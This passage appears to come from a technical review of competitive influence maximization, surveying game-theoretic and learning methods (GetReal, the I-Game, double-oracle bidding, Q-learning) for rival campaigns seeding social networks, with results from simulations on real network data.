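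The researchers ran simulations with 3,000 artificial people and with 4,038 people from Facebook data, placing each group on a two-dimensional map of opinions. A parameter σ sets how far apart two people can be and still interact. In both cases, the adversary did worst when σ was very low or very high. At low σ, its message couldn't spread beyond small groups of like-minded people. At high σ, everybody was connected to everybody, and the two messages cancelled out wherever they started. At intermediate values, the adversary could win over one part of the population, and for some of these values it won over most of the artificial population. Bayiz and colleagues warn that a platform could make matters worse by changing homophily without knowing its current level.

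The result at low σ resembles the blocking condition, because tight groups stop a message in both models. The result at high σ resembles Watts's only superficially. Dense networks in Watts's model resist adoption because one adopter is too small a share of anyone's friends, whereas here a rival's message cancels the first. The simulations gave the adversary an advantage, since extreme messages cost the defender four times as much. They only approximate the equilibrium, and the Facebook results fluctuate as σ changes, so they are better evidence of a pattern in the middle range of σ than of that range's exact limits.

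In *When not to target negative ties?* (Chakraborty, Brede and colleagues, 2025), some ties are negative, meaning they represent distrust. At each step, a random person picks either a neighbour or one of two rival campaigns and copies its opinion, or takes the opposite opinion if the tie is negative. The campaigns can divide their budgets as finely as they like, and they keep spending until average support settles.

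Chakraborty and colleagues first tested a network of 4,734 Bitcoin traders, in which 8.6 per cent of ties were negative, meaning distrust. One campaign had a quarter of its rival's budget, and the rival spent equally on every trader. The smaller campaign won 39.1 per cent of opinions when it took the negative ties into account and 35.8 per cent when it treated every tie as positive, a relative gain of about 9 per cent.

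The gain depended on the rival's strategy in artificial networks of 1,000 people where about a fifth of ties were negative. Half the people had many positive ties and the other half had few, and negative ties were assigned to the well-connected half first.

| Rival's strategy | Largest relative gain from knowing the negative ties |
|---|---|
| Avoids people with negative ties | 17.85% |
| Spends equally on everyone | 10.32% |
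| Targets only people with negative ties | 5.75% |

According to the paper's abstract, the gain is insignificant against a rival who targets people indiscriminately. That is hard to reconcile with the middle row or the Bitcoin result.

Knowing which ties were negative could stop being an advantage when both campaigns adjusted to each other. On networks of 200 people, one campaign had this knowledge, the other assumed all ties were positive, and each saw the other's spending after every round. When the informed campaign had a small budget, it avoided people with negative ties. Its rival responded by moving money away from them too, and so benefited from the informed campaign's knowledge. The informed campaign won fewer votes than it would have if neither had known about the negative ties.

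This leak could also happen in a threshold game, because a follower who sees the leader's seeds can learn which people the leader considers valuable. The size of the loss and the budgets at which it occurs are specific to the voter model. If some friends counted against a product in a threshold model, spread would no longer be monotone, and the usual greedy guarantee would fail even without a rival.

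## Finding equilibria on real network data

On a network of 10,000 people, a firm with ten seeds can choose among about 2.7 × 10³³ seed sets. The payoff table for two such firms has about 7.5 × 10⁶⁶ cells, and estimating one cell takes many simulated cascades. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is also hard in general, so researchers who work with real networks solve a smaller game. Some let firms choose among a few seeding algorithms. Others start with a few choices and add best replies. Others let firms reply in turn, in a game with a proven limit on how much spread they can lose.

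### Choosing an algorithm instead of seeds

*GetReal* (Li, Bhowmick and colleagues, 2015) studies a game in which each firm picks an algorithm to choose its seeds. With two firms and two algorithms, the payoff table has only four cells. The study used two collaboration networks, Hep and Phy, with 15,233 and 37,154 people, and a network of 2.4 million Wikipedia users. Each firm had 10 to 50 seeds and chose between a greedy algorithm and a quicker rule that picks well-connected people but discounts links to seeds already chosen.

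Products spread by independent cascade, with either the same success probability on every edge or, in the weighted cascade, a probability that falls with the number of connections the target has. People choose each product with probability proportional to the number of their neighbours who have newly adopted it. If both firms pick the same seed, each is equally likely to get it, and the other doesn't choose a replacement.

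In five of the six combinations of network and cascade, Li and colleagues found a pure equilibrium in which both firms use the same algorithm. On Hep with equal probabilities, both used greedy. On Hep under the weighted cascade, they found only a mixed equilibrium, in which each firm uses greedy with probability 0.582 and the quicker rule otherwise. Each firm then won about 7 per cent more people than when both chose at random. This comparison doesn't test the equilibrium, because both firms' behaviour changes at once.

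GetReal searches only for equilibria in which both firms use the same strategy. Li and colleagues argue that a firm would reject an equilibrium that left it behind its rival, but that firm could not do better by switching algorithms unilaterally. In a two-by-two game with interchangeable firms, if a firm gains by switching whenever both use the same algorithm, then both outcomes in which they use different algorithms are pure equilibria. This condition holds for the game on Hep under the weighted cascade, which therefore has two pure equilibria that GetReal excludes.

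Medjahed, Molina and Tejada (2025), in *Effectiveness of Centrality Measures for Competitive Influence Diffusion in Social Networks*, extended this approach to nine algorithms in a framework they call the I-Game, and looked for all the equilibria. Six of the algorithms rank people by a standard centrality measure, and a seventh discounts links to existing seeds. The other two, CELF and IMM, are fast methods that have the greedy algorithm's guarantee for a single planner.

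They solved 48 games, one for each combination of four networks, four budgets (5, 10, 15 and 20 seeds) and three rules for shared seeds. The networks were physics co-authors (9,877 people), Facebook users at MIT (6,402), Wikipedia voters (7,115) and members of the review site Epinions (75,879). Products again spread by independent cascade, with a success probability between 0.01 and 0.1 depending on the network.

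| Rule for shared seeds | Games with a pure equilibrium where both firms use the same algorithm |
|---|---|
| Random choice, and the loser doesn't replace the seed | 5 of 16 |
| The firm that ranked the person higher wins, and the loser picks another seed | 15 of 16 |
| Random choice at first, then replacements under the ranking rule | 14 of 16 |

Replacing lost seeds matters because similar algorithms pick many of the same people. If both firms use IMM on Epinions with ten seeds each, the first rule leaves them with ten seeds between them, and each expects 297 adopters. Under the third rule, they have 20 seeds between them and each expects 380 adopters. Without replacements, the firms do better to use different algorithms. In one pure equilibrium, again with ten seeds each, one firm uses closeness, which favours people a short distance from everyone else, and the other uses eigenvector centrality,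 which favours people whose contacts are central. The firms then expect 347 and 342 adopters.

Best replies cycle on the co-author network, as they do in small examples. With 15 seeds each and no replacements, the best reply to the discount rule is to seed the people with the most links. The best reply to that is to seed by closeness, and the best reply to closeness is the discount rule. In the mixed equilibrium, firms use the discount rule with probability 0.16, links with probability 0.64 and closeness with probability 0.20.

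Switching strategies in these games can change a firm's payoff very little. With five seeds on the same network, if both firms use Katz centrality, which counts all the paths to a person but gives long ones less weight, each expects 372 adopters. A firm that switched to closeness would gain fewer than four. Medjahed and colleagues report a mixed equilibrium that uses Katz with probability 0.73. They also give a second set of payoff estimates for this game, which differ by about 0.6 of an adopter in two cells and imply a probability of 0.69. The exact mixture is therefore sensitive to simulation error.

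### Fast spreaders against wide spreaders

Li and colleagues say that GetReal finds the algorithm that is best for a firm whatever its rival does. Medjahed and colleagues found such an algorithm in only three of their 48 games. They also found that on three of the four networks, some other method always did better than IMM and CELF, the methods with the widest spread when there was no rival.

Their explanation is speed. On the co-author network with ten seeds, Katz seeds achieve 51 per cent of their final spread within five steps, compared with 42 per cent for IMM. People reached early can block a rival, while a slower campaign may find its route closed. Medjahed and colleagues measure speed with an index that adds up the expected number of adopters after each step, giving later steps less weight. If σ_t is the spread after t steps without a rival, the index is

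Σ wᵗσ_t,

with w = 0.6 in their tests.

The index fits most but not all of the results. On Epinions with five seeds, it is higher for the best-connected people (207) than for IMM (200), but IMM was the best choice against every rival algorithm under the third rule for shared seeds. Medjahed and colleagues chose the value of w to separate the algorithms they were comparing, so the index still needs testing on networks that weren't used to design it.

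### Stable among two algorithms, unstable among seeds

A pair of algorithms can be an equilibrium even though a firm could gain by picking a seed that neither algorithm suggests. Suppose node a influences a hub, h, which influences ten followers, and a separate hub, g, influences eight others. Every edge has weight 1, each firm picks one seed, and a fair coin decides which firm gets a seed that both pick. The greedy algorithm picks a, which has a spread of 12, and an algorithm that counts links picks h, which has a spread of 11. If both firms count links, each expects 5.5 adopters. A firm that switched to the greedy algorithm would get only 1, because its rival would hold h, but a firm that picked g would get 9.

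| | Blue uses greedy | Blue counts links |
|---|---|---|
| Red uses greedy | 6, 6 | 1, 11 |
| Red counts links | 11, 1 | 5.5, 5.5 |

Counting links is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both seed h in this table's only equilibrium. But either firm could win nine people instead of 5.5 by seeding g while the other stays at h. When firms can choose any seed, this network has no pure equilibrium, because the best reply to a is h, the best reply to h is g, and the best reply to g is a. Nobody in the network has more than one in-neighbour, so the example holds under all the threshold rules that settle shared seeds with a fair coin.

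Neither GetReal nor the I-Game study tests its equilibria against seeds chosen to beat them. Their results can guide a firm that knows its rival will use one of the listed algorithms, but they don't show that either firm's seeds are a best response to the other's.

### Adding best replies to a small game

The double-oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, solves this problem by searching beyond the current list. An "oracle" here is a procedure that finds a best reply. The method works as follows:

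1. Give each firm a short list of choices, perhaps only one.
2. Fill in the payoff table for those lists and find an equilibrium, allowing the firms to randomise.
3. For each firm, search all its possible choices for a best reply to the rival's equilibrium mixture.
4. If a best reply beats what the firm already expects, add it to that firm's list and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

In the example above, both firms start by seeding *h*. The best reply is *g*, which raises a firm's spread from 5.5 to 9, so both firms add *g* to their options. The new table has an equilibrium in which each firm seeds *h* with probability 0.65 and *g* with probability 0.35, and expects about 7.4 adopters. Seeding *a* would win 12 people if the rival seeded *g* and one if the rival seeded *h*, or 4.85 on average. Seeding a follower would win at most one person. No reply improves on 7.4, so the method stops.

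The result is an equilibrium of the full game, although the final table contains only four of the full game's 441 cells. If the search in step 3 is exact, the method stops only when neither firm can gain by switching to any other available choice. It must stop eventually because each round adds a new choice and the number of choices is finite. In the worst case, it adds every choice before stopping.

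With an approximate search, the method can stop too early. If the search guarantees only 63 per cent of the best reply's spread, as the greedy algorithm does in some models, a firm with 100 expected adopters when the method stops might still be able to raise that number to as many as 158 by changing its seeds.

### Bidding for influential people

Ansari, Dadgar and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Influence Maximization*, applied the double-oracle method to real networks in a game where two firms compete only for people on a fixed list, chosen beforehand by an algorithm for their influence. The firms divide their budgets among these people in whole units, and each person becomes a seed for the firm that offers more, with ties broken at random. Even with this restriction, a firm with 20 units and a list of 25 people has about 1.76 trillion ways to spend its budget.

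Ansari and colleagues chose this game because firms that select seeds with good algorithms tend to pick the same people. They ran four algorithms with the greedy guarantee on four networks, and on each network the algorithms had nine or ten of their ten seeds in common.

A firm's payoff in their game is its own spread minus its rival's, which makes the game zero-sum. If the firms have equal budgets, a firm that plays an equilibrium mixture can't lose on average, whatever its rival does. But an equilibrium of this game isn't necessarily an equilibrium when firms care only about their own spread.

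To avoid running a new simulation for every pair of bids, Ansari and colleagues give each influential person a fixed value. Like Lin and Lui, they trace live edges backwards from randomly sampled people. If three of these influential people could have influenced a sampled person, each gets a third of the credit. A firm gains a person's value if it outbids its rival, loses that value if it is outbid, and gets zero if the bids are equal.

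The total payoff is then a sum over people, so dynamic programming can find an exact best reply. In one of their examples, four people are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each firm has three units. The rival bids two units on the first person and puts its last unit on the third person with probability 0.8 or the second with probability 0.2. The best reply puts all three units on the first person, which gains 4 and loses an average of 0.6 on the second and 1.6 on the third, for an expected total of 1.8.

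A person's worth as a seed depends on who else is a seed, which fixed values leave out. If two people on the list can each reach the same 100 followers, each is valued at 50, although either would win all 100 if the other were not a seed. To measure the error, Ansari and colleagues assigned 50 influential people at random to Red, Blue or neither and compared the predicted difference in spread with the simulated difference. The average error was between 6 and 16 adopters on three networks but 84 on a file-sharing network. Even if no payoff were off by more than 84, a firm could gain up to 168 adopters by leaving the calculated equilibrium.

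They tested budgets of 10, 20 and 30 units on networks of 4,039 to 9,877 people, using independent cascades.

| Units per firm | Rounds | Running time | When the method stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 to 72 | 43 seconds to about 6 minutes | No better reply |
| 20 | 101 to 171 | 0.9 to 11 hours | No better reply |
| 30 | 150 to 184 | 8 to 47 hours | Combined possible gain below 0.5 or 1 |

The equilibrium mixtures were much harder to beat than simple plans. On the Facebook network with ten units, a firm that bid one unit on each of ten people lost all 1,000 simulated contests against the best reply to that plan, by an average of 506 adopters. The equilibrium mixture lost to the same reply by an average of 6.

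It did worse on the file-sharing network with 20 units, where it lost by an average of 51. With 1,000 contests and a standard deviation of 416, this average is about four standard errors below zero. An exact equilibrium mixture couldn't lose on average, so this loss probably comes from the simplified payoffs.

### One round of replies among competing products

A single owner may want several competing products to reach as many suitable people as possible in total. *Collective Influence Maximization for Multiple Competing Products with an Awareness-to-Influence Model* (Tsaras, Trimponias and colleagues, 2021) approaches this problem by treating each product as a player. The owner can use the resulting seeds even if they do not form an equilibrium.

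As in the OR model, awareness of each product spreads independently. People then adopt the product that suits them best among those they know about, breaking ties in favor of the one they heard of first. Products can share seeds. A product's payoff is the sum of its adopters' suitability scores, which run from 0 to 1.

The method starts without seeds and lets each product make one approximate best reply to the products that have already moved. Because the game is a valid utility game, the known bound limits the loss to a factor of about 2.58 if these replies reach a stable point. A pure equilibrium isn't guaranteed, however, so Tsaras and colleagues also bound the result after one round. The total is at least

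(e − 1)/(2e − 1 + eρ)

of the best possible, where ρ measures how much the products gain at one another's expense. To calculate it, take each product's payoff when it moves, subtract what it adds to the total, sum these differences, and divide by the final total. If ρ is 0, the guarantee is 38.7 per cent. If ρ is 1, it is about 24 per cent.

Tsaras and colleagues tested this method under independent cascades and linear thresholds. In the threshold version, each person has a separate random threshold for each product, and influence is stronger when the product suits that person. The networks came from Last FM (1,318 users), Gowalla (12,748), Flixster (96,369) and Foursquare (2.1 million). The tests used 4 to 64 products, with budgets of 1 to 50 seeds per product.

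The method always did better than choosing each product's seeds separately, and its advantage grew with the number of products. With 64 products and ten seeds each, the gain exceeded 40 per cent in some tests. Gains were similar under cascade and threshold models, except on Flixster. The guarantee was at least 20 per cent in every test that measured it, and sometimes came close to its maximum of 38.7 per cent.

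On Gowalla and Last FM, the total improved slightly in round two and by less in round three, then stayed steady. A steady total doesn't prove that the products have reached an equilibrium, because one product can still gain at another's expense.

### Learning to beat a rival

Reinforcement learning can find a reply by trial and error. In a method Lin, Lin and Chen proposed in 2015, firms seed the network over several rounds, choosing a seeding algorithm each time. Ansari and colleagues report that the method uses a competitive linear threshold model and rewards a firm for its final lead in adopters. According to *A Survey on Influence Maximization* (2022), a firm that knows its rival's strategy learns to beat it through Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action. If the rival's strategy is unknown, the method looks for a Nash equilibrium instead.

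Later methods handle more decisions. *A Novel Nested Q-Learning Method to Tackle Time-Constrained Competitive Influence Maximization* also covers budget allocation and timing, and reports rewards up to 50 per cent higher than those of STORM-Q, an earlier Q-learning method. Other researchers study firms that must discover the network as they compete, using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the values. Kopacz (2024), in *Competitive Influence Maximization in Trust-Based Social Networks With Deep Q-Learning*, applies it to networks of trust. Li, Wang and colleagues allow the strength of links to change, but they use linear thresholds only for cooperating influences and model competing ones with independent cascades.

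A method that beats a particular rival has found a good reply but not necessarily an equilibrium, because the rival may have a better reply of its own. The double-oracle method can use learned replies in place of exact search, but a better reply may exist even when the learner fails to find one. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a 2024 survey of this approach, cites the work of Ansari and colleagues.

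### From simulated spread to real adoption

The networks in these studies are real, but the competition is simulated. Tsaras and colleagues knew of no data set that included measured influence probabilities, competing products and how well each product suited each user. They learned the probabilities for Flixster and Last FM from data, but had to assign them by rule for Gowalla and Foursquare. *Online Competitive Influence Maximization* points out that most seeding methods assume firms know these probabilities, although firms often don't. A calculated equilibrium may therefore be stable under the assumed probabilities but not under the real ones.

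There is even less evidence on threshold models. GetReal, the I-Game study and Ansari and colleagues' bidding game were all tested with independent cascades. Medjahed and colleagues leave the competitive linear threshold model for future work. Tsaras and colleagues did test linear thresholds, but their products can't block one another's spread, so their results don't show what happens when people keep the first product that reaches them. The best algorithm under cascades may also do badly under fixed thresholds, where seeds may need to be close together.
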